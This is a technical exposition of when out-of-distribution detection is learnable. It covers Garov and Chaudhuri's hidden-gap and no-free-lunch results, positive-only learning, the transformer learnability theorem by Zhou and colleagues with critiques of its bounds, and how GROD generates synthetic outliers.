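Fang and colleagues call detection learnable only if one sample size works for every allowed pair of distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri relax this requirement and find several assumptions under which detection is learnable, even in infinite input spaces.

### A sample size that depends on the data

Suppose inputs come from places spaced 10 km apart along an endless road. ID inputs come equally often from $k$ of these places, and outliers come only from the others. The memorising learner accepts only the places in its training sample, so with $n$ examples it wrongly rejects an expected share $(1-1/k)^n$ of the ID data. Reducing this share to 5% takes about 300 examples if $k = 100$ and about 30,000 if $k = 10{,}000$.

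If $k$ is at most 100, then 300 examples are enough in every case, and detection is uniformly learnable. If $k$ has no limit, some finite number of examples is enough for each $k$, but no single number is enough for every case, so detection is non-uniformly learnable.

The learner doesn't need $k$ in advance, because it can test itself on fresh ID examples. If 59 in a row fall in regions it already accepts, then with 95% confidence it misses at most 5% of the ID data. Otherwise it collects more examples and tests again, making the test stricter each time to keep the total chance of stopping too early below 5%. Garov and Chaudhuri's definition requires a learner that stops by itself in this way, so the user can tell when it has enough data but can't predict the amount beforehand.

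This theory covers only the decision to accept or reject. If the supports are disjoint, a user can add an ordinary classifier for the accepted inputs, and the combined system is learnable whenever both parts are. If they overlap, the two-step system can be worse than a single joint decision. Suppose that two equally common classes and the outliers all have the same distribution, and that 40% of inputs are outliers. The best detector accepts everything, since most inputs are ID, but the classifier then mislabels half of the ID inputs. The total error is 70%, whereas rejecting everything gives 60%.

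### Outliers hidden in a small gap

Garov and Chaudhuri let the learner output any accept-or-reject rule at all and assume only that the supports are disjoint. Even non-uniform learning is then impossible. The proof hides the outliers in a gap too small for the learner to notice:

1. Spread the ID data evenly between 0 and 1. The learner stops after a finite number of examples, say 1,000.
2. Remove the ID data from a gap one billionth wide, and put all the outliers at a single number $y$ inside it. The chance that any of the 1,000 original examples fell in the gap is about one in a million, so the learner almost always returns the same rule as before.
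3. The gap could be anywhere. To keep its average risk at or below $\lambda$ in every case, the learner must accept each number between 0 and 1 with a probability of at most about $\lambda/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of outliers.
4. On the original ID data, the learner therefore accepts at most a share $\lambda/\alpha$ on average. Its risk there is at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\lambda/\alpha)$, which must not exceed $\lambda$.

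Solving for $\lambda$ gives a floor of

$$\lambda \ge \alpha(1-\alpha)$$

Every learner has an average risk of at least 25% on some allowed pair of distributions if half of the inputs are outliers, and at least 9% if a tenth are.

The same construction gives a higher lower bound on the risk. Suppose the learner accepts a share $v$ of the interval on average, and the outliers are equally likely to be at any position. The learner then accepts the outliers with probability $v$ and rejects a share $1-v$ of the ID data, for a risk of $\alpha v + (1-\alpha)(1-v)$. This is at least $\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$. A detector can match that bound without training data, by accepting everything or rejecting everything, so training data do not improve the worst-case risk.

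The proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They had proposed that detection is learnable if two conditions hold: ordinary supervised learning works for the hypothesis space, and every domain meets their linear condition. Consider the rules that accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. Their VC dimension is 1, since no rule rejects two of these numbers, so supervised learning is easy. For each hidden outlier $y$, the rule that leaves out $y$ makes no errors, so the linear condition holds too. The learner still fails because nothing in the ID data identifies $y$. (In the full proof, the ID data from the gap move to the number 3. Every rule can accept 3 as well without changing the VC dimension.)

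### Two no-free-lunch theorems

A no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learner can do well on every problem. In Garov and Chaudhuri's version, uniform learning is impossible if arbitrarily large sets of inputs can be split into in-distribution inputs and outliers in every possible way, and if probability can be distributed freely within the supports.

Suppose a learner gets 100 examples. Take 300 places, of which 200 are ID and 100 produce outliers. The sample covers at most 100 of the ID places, so at least 100 ID places remain that the learner can't distinguish from the 100 outlier places. If it rejects every place it hasn't seen, it loses at least half of the ID data. If it accepts them all, it accepts every outlier. The average risk is therefore at least

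$$\min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\right)$$

A learner with more examples faces the same problem with more places.

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, prove a simpler theorem about a detector that is already fixed. For any detector and any ID distribution, some outlier distribution makes the detector no better than random guessing. If ID inputs and outliers are equally common, the error rate is

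$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + P_{\text{ID}}(\text{reject}) - P_{\text{out}}(\text{reject})\big)$$

A detector that rejects 5% of in-distribution (ID) inputs and accepts every outlier has an error of 52.5%. The theorem allows outliers to have the same distribution as ID inputs, so it doesn't rule out good detection when the two distributions have disjoint supports.

Seleznova and colleagues change the detector's goal to finding the support of the ID distribution and flagging everything outside it, whatever the outliers look like. This target is well defined, but the hidden-gap proof shows that a detector can't always locate it well enough from a finite sample.

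A detector can provably identify some individual inputs as outliers. Suppose every in-distribution (ID) feature vector has a third coordinate of zero. An input with features (1, 1, 0.2) must then lie outside the ID support, provided the features change continuously with the input. An input with features (100, −50, 0) may also be an outlier, but checking the third coordinate can't show it. GradPCA applies the idea to gradients, the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. For ID inputs, these lie mostly along a few directions associated with the known classes.

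In practice the ID directions are estimates. Let $\lambda_C$ be the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the true feature covariance matrix, and $\epsilon$ the error in the estimated matrix. An input is certainly outside the support if the share of its squared feature length along the estimated directions is below

$$1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda_C - \epsilon}$$

With $\lambda_C = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 78%. Once $\epsilon$ reaches a third of $\lambda_C$, the limit is zero and the test can't certify any input.

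### Balls around the training points

To get positive results, Garov and Chaudhuri start from a cautious rule. The learner considers every allowed domain that could have produced its sample, and accepts an input only if it could not be an outlier in any of them. This rule never accepts an outlier, so the remaining question is how much ID data it rejects. The answer depends on the assumption:

| Assumption | Learner | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
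|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | None | No | No |
| Outliers more than $\tau$ away from all ID inputs | Balls of radius $\tau$ | Yes | If the ID data are bounded |
| Disjoint supports, smooth ID or outlier density | Small balls or grid cells | Yes | If the ID data are bounded |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support | None in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support, ID density exists | Convex hull | Yes | No, even if the ID data are bounded |

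"Bounded" means that the ID support has a diameter below some limit $R$ that the learner knows in advance.

If every outlier is more than a known distance $\tau$ from the ID support, the learner can safely accept everything within $\tau$ of a training point. Take $\tau = 1$ and the training points (0, 0), (1.5, 0) and (4, 3). The learner accepts an input at (0.6, 0.7), which is 0.92 from the first point, and one at (4.5, 3.5), which is 0.71 from the third. It rejects an input at (2.7, 0), because the nearest training point is 1.2 away and the input could be either an outlier or an unfamiliar ID input. If a fourth training point is added at (2.4, 0.4), the input is 0.5 from it and can't be an outlier, so the learner accepts it.

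When the ID data are bounded, the required sample size follows from dividing the space into small cubes. In $d$ dimensions, cubes with sides of $\tau/\sqrt{d}$ are small enough that one training point makes the learner accept its whole cube. At most $M = (2\sqrt{d}\,R/\tau)^d$ cubes cover the ID data. The learner can ignore cubes that contain less than a share $\epsilon/M$ of the ID data, because together they hold at most $\epsilon$. It hits all the others with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

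$$n \ge \frac{M}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

In two dimensions, with $R = 5$, $\tau = 1$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, $M$ is 200 and about 33,000 examples are enough. For features with 768 dimensions, $M$ exceeds $10^{1500}$ even if $R$ is only twice $\tau$. This makes the bound useless, though real features usually vary in far fewer directions. Without the limit $R$, the ID data can lie in any number of distant places, as along the road, and only non-uniform learning is possible.

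The ball learner is a nearest-neighbour detector with its threshold set at $\tau$, so the theorem gives some support to distance-based detection. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because real data have helpful properties such as this gap. They also note that their theory is about a learner's worst-case performance, whereas nobody chooses benchmark outliers to defeat a particular detector. Both explanations are plausible, but the theorems don't establish that any real dataset has the gap.

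### Smooth densities

Near outliers may come arbitrarily close to the ID data, so no fixed $\tau$ may exist. A limit on how quickly a density changes can replace the gap. The condition, called Hölder continuity, is

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le C\,\|x - x'\|^{\gamma}$$

The learner must know $C$ and $\gamma$ in advance.

Suppose inputs are numbers, ID inputs lie in an interval of length 1, and the outlier density changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the ID and outlier supports are disjoint, the outlier density is zero at every ID input, so it is at most 0.02 at any point within 0.01 of an ID input. A learner that accepts inputs within 0.01 of a training point and rejects the rest accepts a region of length at most 1.02, which contains at most about 2% of the outliers. Reducing the distance to 0.001 lowers this bound to about 0.2%, but the learner then needs more examples to cover the ID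 data.

If the ID density is smooth but the outlier density need not be, outliers may be concentrated at single points, so one nearby training example is no longer enough to accept a region. But because the ID density is smooth, ID inputs must be rare near any outlier. The learner can therefore divide the space into cells and accept only those with enough training examples. It rejects few ID inputs because the sparse cells contain few of them.

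The shared limit on steepness is essential. Garov and Chaudhuri note that the hidden-gap proof also works when both distributions have densities, because a steep enough density can rise and fall inside any gap.

### The convex hull and the circle

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the ID support is convex, it contains the convex hull of the training points, which is the smallest convex set around them. The learner can therefore accept every point in the hull without accepting any outliers. In one dimension, the hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest example, and a learner that accepts this interval succeeds uniformly.

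A learner that accepts only inputs inside the convex hull of its training data can fail in the plane. Suppose 99% of the ID data lie exactly on the edge of a disc and 1% lie inside. The hull of 1,000 training points on the edge is a polygon with 1,000 corners. If the points are evenly spaced, the polygon covers more than 99.999% of the disc's area but touches the edge only at its corners. A new ID input on the edge almost certainly falls between two corners, just outside the polygon. The learner therefore accepts at most 1% of the ID data, however many examples it has.

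No other learner can solve this problem. The sliver between two neighbouring corners might contain ID data, or it might be missing from the ID support and contain the outliers. The disc stays convex when a straight cut removes the sliver, so convexity doesn't help the learner decide which case holds. The floor is again $\alpha(1-\alpha)$.

The hull does work if the ID distribution has a density, because the edge of a convex set has zero area and so contains no ID data. But a density can be concentrated in a thin ring just inside the edge. If the hull has 1,000 corners evenly spaced around a disc of radius 1, the middle of each side is about 0.000005 from the disc's edge, so the hull misses most of the data in any ring much thinner than that. The number of examples needed grows without limit as the ring gets thinner, so learning is only non-uniform even though the disc is bounded.

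### Learning from positive examples only

Detection with one known class is closely related to positive-only learning, an older problem in learning theory. The learner gets only examples that an unknown target rule accepts, but its error is measured on both accepted and rejected examples. The target belongs to a known set of rules. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes proper learners, which must return a rule from this set, from learners that may return any rule.

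A learner that may return any rule can use the closure of its sample, the set of inputs that every rule consistent with the sample accepts. Garov and Chaudhuri's rule follows the same cautious principle. Learning by closure works exactly when the finite intersections of rules in the class have a finite VC dimension. Half-planes have a VC dimension of 3, so they are easy to learn from both kinds of example, but they fail this condition because their intersections include all convex polygons. Convex polygons can separate any subset of points on a circle from the rest, so their VC dimension is infinite.

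Proper learning, which requires the detector to come from the hypothesis space, is harder still. For the rules with a single cutoff, the closure of a sample is the interval from its smallest to its largest example, which is a good detector but isn't one of these rules. Even if a proper learner chooses at random which side of the cutoff to accept, outliers on one of the two sides have at least a 50% chance of being accepted. The definition of Fang and colleagues also requires proper learning.

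Ben-David and colleagues prove that proper positive-only learning is possible exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and satisfies a condition they call uniform exterior separability. This condition requires that, for any $\eta > 0$, there is a list length $k$ such that every sample has a list of $k$ consistent rules, with each input outside the sample's closure appearing in at most a fraction $\eta$ of them.

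For example, let the class contain $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and every set $\{1, 2, i\}$ with $i \ge 3$. After a sample with many 1s and many 2s, the closure is $\{1, 2\}$, which isn't in the class. The learner can instead return $\{1, 2, i\}$ with $i$ drawn at random from 100 numbers. It then accepts any particular outlier with probability at most 1%.

Their results also confirm that finite VC dimension alone promises little when negative examples are missing. They construct a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn even non-uniformly, although its error can still shrink to zero for each fixed distribution. (Here "non-uniform" lets the sample size depend on the target rule but not on the distribution, a stricter meaning than in the work of Garov and Chaudhuri.)

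### What unlabelled test inputs add

A learner can use a batch of unlabelled test inputs to detect outliers that it couldn't identify from ID data alone. In the hidden-gap proof, half of the test inputs might be the same number $y$, while the ID inputs are spread over an interval and almost never repeat. Among 20 test inputs, about ten would be identical, and the learner could reject $y$.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a general guarantee for this setting in *Beyond Perturbations*. Their learner takes labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and returns a classifier that may abstain. An adversary with full knowledge of the learner may choose the test inputs. If the correct labelling rule belongs to a class of finite VC dimension, the classifier makes few errors on the test inputs and rarely abstains on inputs from the training distribution. No comparable guarantee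 existed before, even for intervals on a line.

The guarantee concerns wrong labels, so the classifier may accept unfamiliar inputs that it labels correctly. For example, an animal classifier should accept a dog in a raincoat if it labels it as a dog. The theorem assumes that the labelling rule gives every input a correct label, so it does not cover an apple shown to this classifier, because no animal label is correct for an apple.

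Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, present SAL, a method that learns from unlabelled data collected in actual use, which mix ID inputs and outliers. SAL first uses a filter to pick out likely outliers, then trains a classifier to separate them from labelled ID data. They prove error bounds for both steps. According to Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, the final classifier has a guarantee on new data when the filter's errors are small.

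The filter has to be accurate when outliers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 unlabelled inputs are outliers, and the filter selects 90% of them along with 2% of the ID inputs. It selects 900 outliers and 180 ID inputs, so a sixth of the training "outliers" are really ID. If only 100 of the 10,000 inputs are outliers, the same filter selects 90 outliers and 198 ID inputs. As with outlier exposure, the final classifier may still miss new kinds of outlier.

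### A guarantee from a measured score gap

If a user has examples of the outliers, a guarantee can come from the scores themselves. Sekeh and Wisell prove one for detectors that compare images with class names. Let $\gamma$ be the difference between the average scores of ID images and outliers, and $\nu$ the sum of the two variances. If $\gamma$ is positive, then

$$\text{AUROC} \ge \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + \nu}$$

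The proof compares the scores of one random ID image and one random outlier. The difference between these scores has mean $\gamma$ and variance $\nu$, and Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, bounds the probability that the difference is zero or negative.

Suppose the gap is 0.05 and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.02. The bound guarantees an AUROC of at least 76%, while normally distributed scores would give 96%. With a gap of 0.01, the guarantee falls to 11%, which is below chance (50%). The bound exceeds 50% only when the gap is larger than $\sqrt{\nu}$, which is 0.028 in this example.

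With the gap of 0.05, a threshold halfway between the two averages is also guaranteed to accept at least 61% of ID images and at most 39% of outliers. To guarantee that some threshold accepts 95% of ID images and at most 5% of outliers, the gap would have to be about 8.7 standard deviations, compared with 3.3 if the scores were known to be normal. Sekeh and Wisell acknowledge that their bounds are conservative, and did not test them on real data.

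The average outlier score can't be calculated from ID images, so the guarantee applies only to outliers whose scores have the measured average and spread. In this setting, the outliers are images from other tasks that the model has encountered, so their scores can be measured. For an unknown kind of outlier, the user would have to assume a gap, as the ball learner assumes $\tau$.

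## The learnability theorem for transformers

Fang and colleagues proved that fully connected networks can learn detection with disjoint supports only if the input space is finite. Zhou and colleagues extend this result to transformers. Their Theorem 3.2 assumes that the supports are disjoint and that the loss for rejecting a known input is at least as large as the loss for confusing two known classes. Under these assumptions, transformers can learn detection if and only if the input space is finite.

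"Learnable" again means uniformly learnable from ID data alone, and the hypothesis space includes transformers of every depth and width.

### The two halves of the proof

The first half assumes a finite input space and shows that some transformer can assign any labels to the inputs. With two known classes, for example, the network has three outputs, and each input gets target logits of (1, 0, 0) for class A, (0, 1, 0) for class B or (0, 0, 1) for rejection. Because the inputs are separate points, some continuous function passes through all the targets. Transformers are universal approximators, which means that some transformer comes as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded region. If every logit is within 0.4 of its target, the correct logit is at least 0.6 and the others are at most 0.4, so the network gives the intended label.

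Transformers can therefore produce every accept-or-reject rule, as Theorem 9 of Fang and colleagues requires. The theorem relies on a learner that memorises its training inputs and rejects all others.

The second half assumes an infinite input space. A transformer of any fixed depth and width has a finite VC dimension. With suitable constant terms in its last layer, it can also accept every input or reject every input. These properties meet the conditions of the impossibility theorem for disjoint supports (Theorem 5), so detection is not learnable.

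Neither half depends on attention. The same theorem holds for any family of networks that can approximate all continuous functions and has a finite VC dimension at each fixed size. Zhou and colleagues note that convolutional networks would need separate approximation results. Those results would change the network sizes in the theorem but not the requirement of a finite input space.

### Narrow and deep, or wide with two layers

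Theorem 3.2 also gives two architectures meant to be sufficient. Let $\tau$ be the number of tokens in an input and $d$ the number of values in each token.

The first architecture is narrow and deep. Its token vectors have length $d$, and each block has two attention heads and four hidden units. The keys, queries and values are single numbers. The required depth is

$$O\big(\tau\,(1/\delta)^{d\tau}\big)$$

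This architecture comes from *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019). Their proof divides the input space into cubes of side $\delta$ and approximates the target by a function that is constant on each cube (summarized in *An EM Approach to Non-autoregressive Conditional Sequence Generation*, 2020). The depth grows with the number of cubes. For the points in the toy experiment, $d = 2$ and $\tau = 1$, so $\delta = 0.1$ gives 100 cubes and a depth on the order of 100 blocks.

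The second architecture has only two blocks and relies on Jiang and Li's *Approximation Rate of the Transformer Architecture for Sequence Modeling* (2023). Zhou and colleagues place $K+1$ small transformers, each computing one logit, side by side inside one large transformer. Zeros in the weight matrices keep the small transformers from affecting one another. With $w = \tau(2\tau d + 1)$, the large transformer has token vectors of length $2w(K+1)$ and the same number of hidden units. For the toy data, $w = 5$ and $K = 2$, so both are 30. For a CIFAR-10 photograph cut into 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, both are about 8.7 million, whereas ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, uses vectors of length 768.

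The stated width of the second architecture cannot be enough in general, because it does not depend on the number of possible inputs. According to the second half of the proof, a network of this fixed size has some finite VC dimension $v$. If the input space is finite but has more than $v+1$ inputs, the argument behind Theorem 5 still applies, and detection is not learnable with this network, so the width has to grow with the input space. Zhou and colleagues describe Jiang and Li's approximation result as one for fixed depth and infinite width. The main statement of Theorem 3.2 still holds, because its hypothesis space includes every width.

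### Digital inputs are always finite

There are $256^{3072}$ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, or about $10^{7398}$, and about $10^{601}$ possible texts of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Any computer input with a fixed maximum size comes from a finite space, so every detection task on such inputs with disjoint supports is learnable under Theorem 3.2. The theorem applies equally to near outliers, such as CIFAR-100 photographs, and far outliers, such as random noise.

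The theorem also sets no limit on the size of the network. With $\delta = 1/256$, which gives every CIFAR-10-sized image its own cube, the depth formula for the narrow architecture comes to about $10^{7400}$ blocks.

Detection is not learnable with a network of realistic size. A transformer with 100 million 32-bit weights can represent at most $2^{3.2\text{ billion}}$ different functions, so its VC dimension is at most 3.2 billion. There are far more possible photographs than that, so Theorem 5's argument applies. The network may still detect outliers well in practice, because the definition of learnability requires success on every pair of disjoint distributions, including pairs that randomly assign almost identical photographs to opposite sides.

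Zhou and colleagues add that if a transformer is learnable, any wider and deeper one is too. This is true when the smaller network can produce every labelling, because the larger one can produce them all too. Other hypothesis spaces can lose learnability when they grow. A space with one classifier is trivially learnable, but adding a second can make it unlearnable.

### Would unlimited capacity help?

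The second half of the proof covers each fixed depth and width separately, but the theorem is about transformers of all sizes together. In Remark B.4, Zhou and colleagues note that the VC dimension may become infinite if depth or width is unlimited. They suggest that detection might then be learnable without a finite input space, and think it is worth studying whether the error approaches zero as capacity grows.

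Garov and Chaudhuri had already ruled this out for the definition of learnability in Theorem 3.2. Their hidden-gap proof holds for learners of any capacity. It extends to transformers because a large enough one can reject the single hidden outlier and accept nearly all the ID data. The lowest possible risk is therefore zero, but no learner can reliably get close to it.

Their no-free-lunch theorem likewise rules out uniform learning on infinite spaces of isolated points. The "only if" part of Theorem 3.2 therefore holds for transformers of all sizes together, though the VC argument alone does not prove it.

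Extra capacity helps under the weaker, non-uniform definition. In the endless-road example, a network of fixed size can memorise only a limited number of ID places, but a learner with no size limit can eventually memorise enough of them. On a continuous input space, disjoint supports alone are not enough even for non-uniform learning.

Zhou and colleagues think that newer, more expressive architectures may have more relaxed conditions for learnability. Restricting the distributions can relax this particular condition, but making the architecture more expressive cannot. Under the density limits of Theorem 12 of Fang and colleagues, a transformer of fixed size can learn detection even on an infinite input space if it can represent a perfect classifier for each allowed pair of distributions.

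### How the guarantee depends on network size

Theorems 3.4 and 3.5 are meant to cover transformers that are too small for Theorem 3.2. They use a Jackson-type bound, which puts an upper limit on the approximation error for a model of a given size and gives the rate at which the error shrinks as the model grows.

The theorems consider two-block transformers with one attention head. Let $m_h$ be the length of the keys and queries, $r$ the number of hidden units in the feed-forward step, and $n$ the number of possible inputs. For a network that rejects an input when the outlier class has the largest logit, Theorem 3.4 states that the "probability of learnability" satisfies

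$$\mathbf{P} \ge (1-\varepsilon)^{(K+1)^{n+1}}, \qquad \varepsilon = O\left(\frac{1}{m_h^{2\alpha-1}} + \Big(\frac{m_h}{r}\Big)^{\beta}\right)$$

The constants $\alpha > 1/2$ and $\beta > 0$ depend on how smooth the target function is. Longer keys and queries reduce the first part of $\varepsilon$ but increase the second, so each value of $r$ has a best $m_h$.

There are $(K+1)^n$ ways to assign one of $K+1$ answers to each of $n$ inputs, and the network has to approximate $K+1$ logits for each labelling, so the exponent is $(K+1)^{n+1}$. With two known classes and ten possible inputs, there are 59,049 labellings with three logits each, which gives an exponent of 177,147. The bound reaches one half only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.000004.

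The table shows how quickly the requirement grows. Its last column assumes that $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the constants hidden in $O$ all equal 1, so the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is $2/\sqrt{r}$.

| Possible inputs, $n$ | Exponent for $K = 2$ | Largest $\varepsilon$ for a bound of one half | Hidden units, $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 729 | 0.00095 | 4.4 million |
| 10 | 177,147 | 0.0000039 | 260 billion |
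| 20 | 10.5 billion | 0.000000000066 | about $10^{21}$ |

These numbers reflect a loose bound more than the capacity actually needed. A fully connected network with nine hidden units can give ten inputs any labels. It first maps the inputs to ten different points on a line, then fits a curve with nine bends through the desired values. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not tight.

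In the theorem, $n$ is the size of the input space, not the number of training examples, so collecting more photographs of the same size does not change it. The paper nevertheless calls $n$ the amount of data and describes the result as a scaling law in which more complex data require more parameters.

The theorem also requires each input to have more than $K+1$ tokens, so it does not cover the toy experiment, whose inputs have one token each. With 200 known classes, an input needs at least 202 tokens, but a vision transformer that cuts a 224-by-224 image into 16-by-16-pixel patches has only 197, including its class token.

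Theorem 3.5 covers detectors that apply a threshold to a score. Its exponent is larger by one. It also requires that the score be above the threshold throughout some ball of logit vectors and below it throughout another, both with a radius larger than the approximation error. Otherwise, a small error in the logits could move an input to the wrong side of the threshold.

The energy score satisfies this condition at any threshold, since adding a constant to every logit moves the score by the same amount. But with a softmax over just two known classes and a threshold of 0.88, an input gets a low score only if its two logits differ by less than about 2, so no ball in the low-score region can have a radius above 1.41.

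### Is the probability well defined?

Zhou and colleagues define the probability of learnability as a limit of ratios. Each ratio divides the Lebesgue measure of the part of the data on which detection is learnable by the measure of all the data. Lebesgue measure generalizes length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. Theorem 3.4 assumes a finite input space, and a finite set of points has measure zero, so the ratio is 0/0.

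Counting the points instead would avoid the zeros, but learnability is a property of a whole set of allowed distributions, not of individual inputs. Another possible repair is to treat each list of $n$ inputs as one point in a space with $n$ times as many dimensions, and to define the probability as the share of these lists for which the network can produce every labelling. This probability is well defined for lists from a bounded region, but it reaches exactly 1 at a finite network size, because a large enough network can produce every labelling of any $n$ distinct inputs. Remark C.9 states instead that the probability approaches 1 only as the network becomes infinitely large.

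The proof has a related difficulty. Jiang and Li's result bounds the total error over a region of inputs, and Zhou and colleagues use Markov's inequality to limit how much of the region can have a large error. If the average error is 0.01, for example, the error can exceed 0.1 on at most 10% of the region. But ten individual inputs have zero volume, so all ten could lie in that 10%. They also can't be treated as random draws from the region, because the proof builds the target function around them.

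The proof then multiplies probabilities over all logits and labellings, which requires the approximation errors to be independent. It assumes that "the labels are independent", but this does not imply that the errors are. The logits come from the same blocks, so an input that causes a large error in one logit may well cause a large error in another.

The independence assumption matters less than the others. If each of the 177,147 errors has a probability of one in a million, the chance of no error is 83.8% if the errors are independent and at least 82.3% even if they aren't. The lower bound comes from adding the error probabilities. The exponent also lacks a factor of $n$, because each labelling has to be right on all ten inputs and the calculation covers only one.

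Theorem 3.4 therefore does not establish how likely a given transformer is to learn to detect outliers. The underlying idea, that larger networks can represent more labellings, is still correct.

### The loss condition and missed outliers

Theorem 3.2 requires

$$\ell(y_2, y_1) \le \ell(K+1, y_1)$$

for all known classes $y_1$ and $y_2$. The first argument of the loss is the network's answer and the second is the correct label. The left side is the loss for labelling an input of class $y_1$ as $y_2$, and the right side is the loss for rejecting it. Accepting an outlier would have a loss of $\ell(y_1, K+1)$, which does not appear in the condition.

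Three example losses show the difference:

| Confusing two known classes | Rejecting a known input | Accepting an outlier | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 5 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.2 | 100 | No |

The second loss almost ignores missed outliers but meets the condition. The third penalises them heavily and fails it.

Fang and colleagues introduced the condition because their learner accepts or rejects each input before assigning a class, and it accepts every ID input it has memorised. Suppose a photograph is labelled "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half. Under the third loss, answering "cat" gives an average loss of 0.5, while rejecting the photograph gives a loss of only 0.2. The best classifier rejects it, but the learner accepts it and so never reaches the lowest risk. The condition makes the loss for rejecting an ID input at least as large as the loss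 for a wrong class, so rejecting known inputs has no advantage.

A small change to the learner makes the condition unnecessary here. The learner still rejects every input absent from its sample, but it gives each input in the sample the answer with the lowest average loss, which may be rejection. Large enough transformers can represent any such rule on a finite input space. The impossibility half of Theorem 3.2 does not use the condition either, so the whole theorem holds without it.

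Zhou and colleagues interpret the condition differently, as a requirement that the loss penalise confusion between ID inputs and outliers more heavily than confusion among known classes. They argue that ordinary cross-entropy violates this condition and does not train the network to recognise outliers, so they add a second loss. In the abstract of the conference version, they say their theory suggests the penalty for misclassified outliers.

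Cross-entropy depends on probabilities instead of a single answer, so the condition does not apply to it directly, but the closest comparison suggests that cross-entropy meets it. Suppose the correct class is A and the network gives it a probability of 0.01. The loss is 4.61 whether the network gives 0.98 to class B and 0.01 to the outlier class, or the reverse. Rejecting the input therefore produces the same loss as confusing it with B, which the condition allows.

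The second loss merges the known classes and applies cross-entropy to the choice between "known" and "outlier". In the same example, it is 0.01 when the network assigns the highest probability to B and 3.91 when it assigns the highest probability to the outlier class. This loss therefore penalises rejecting an ID input more than assigning it to a known class, which matches the direction of the condition. The loss is useful because it penalises accepting training examples labelled as outliers, an effect that the condition does not concern.

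The theorem therefore does not support using an outlier penalty in training. The risk in the definition of learnability counts accepted outliers, but the learner in the proof avoids accepting them without training on any. The reason to use the penalty is that cross-entropy pushes the outlier logit down when no training example has the outlier label.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They trained transformers with the second loss on artificial data like that of the toy experiment, using zero, one or three clusters of synthetic outliers. Over five random seeds, both classification and detection improved as the outliers became more varied, and were best with three clusters. The weight of the second loss also mattered, because putting more weight on separating known inputs from outliers left less for telling the known classes apart.

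## How GROD makes outliers and trains on them

Ordinary training keeps lowering the outlier logit because no training example has the outlier label. GROD (Generate Rounded OOD Data) supplies examples with that label while it fine-tunes a pretrained transformer, creating them as feature vectors from the ID data alone. The workshop paper *GROD* (Zhou and Wang, 2024) describes an early version of the method, and the 2026 paper by Zhou and colleagues describes a revised one.

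GROD repeats these steps for every batch of training inputs:

1. Compute the feature vector of each input.
2. Find the most extreme features in the batch, using principal component analysis (PCA) and linear discriminant analysis (LDA).
3. Push each extreme feature slightly further out, and draw synthetic outliers from a small Gaussian cluster around the new position.
4. Discard outliers whose Mahalanobis distance from the ID data is too small, then remove some of the rest at random to keep the numbers of ID inputs and outliers in balance.
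5. Give each remaining outlier a soft label, which divides the target probability between the outlier class and the known classes.
6. Pass the ID features and the outliers through the final layer, compute the loss and update the network.

After training, a modified version of ViM computes the detection score. GROD needs only features and logits, so it also works with convolutional networks.

### Finding the extreme features

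PCA finds the directions in which features vary most, without using class labels. The first principal component is the direction with the greatest variance, and each later component is the direction with the greatest variance among those at right angles to the earlier ones.

LDA uses the labels to find directions that separate the classes. It looks for a direction $w$ that maximises

$$\frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top S_W\, w}$$

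where $S_B$ measures how far apart the class centres are and $S_W$ measures the spread within classes.

Suppose two equally common classes have their centres at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and each has a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The total variance is 9 horizontally and 1.25 vertically, so PCA picks the horizontal direction. The class centres do not differ horizontally, so the LDA ratio is 0 in that direction. Vertically it is 1/0.25 = 4, so LDA picks the vertical direction.

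GROD projects the features onto these directions and takes the ones at the ends of each. PCA gives extremes of the whole batch, which lead to outliers around the ID data as a whole. LDA gives extremes of individual classes, which can lead to outliers between classes. In the example, if the lowest feature in the upper class is at (0, 0.2), pushing it 0.1 away from its class centre moves it to (0, 0.1), closer to the other class.

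LDA needs several examples of a class in the same batch. A batch of 64 contains an average of 6.4 examples per class for CIFAR-10, 0.64 for CIFAR-100 and 0.32 for ImageNet-200. GROD therefore uses LDA throughout training on CIFAR-10, only some of the time on CIFAR-100 and almost never on ImageNet-200. It also uses LDA for both text tasks, which are film reviews with two classes and a version of CLINC150 with ten.

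Zhou and colleagues observe that GROD's advantage over other methods grows when LDA is available more often, and take this as a sign that LDA improves the outliers. This is weak evidence because the datasets also differ in difficulty and number of classes. Training on CIFAR-10 with and without LDA would be a more direct test.

### Pushing a feature outward

Let $v$ be an extreme feature and $\mu$ the centre, which is the batch mean for PCA and the class mean for LDA. GROD moves the feature a distance $a$ away from the centre:

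$$v' = v + a\,\frac{v-\mu}{\|v-\mu\|}$$

With the centre at (0, 0), an extreme feature at (3, 4) and $a = 0.1$, the direction from the centre to the feature is (0.6, 0.8). The new position is (3 + 0.06, 4 + 0.08), or (3.06, 4.08), so the distance from the centre grows from 5 to 5.1. GROD then draws outliers from a Gaussian cluster centred on the new position.

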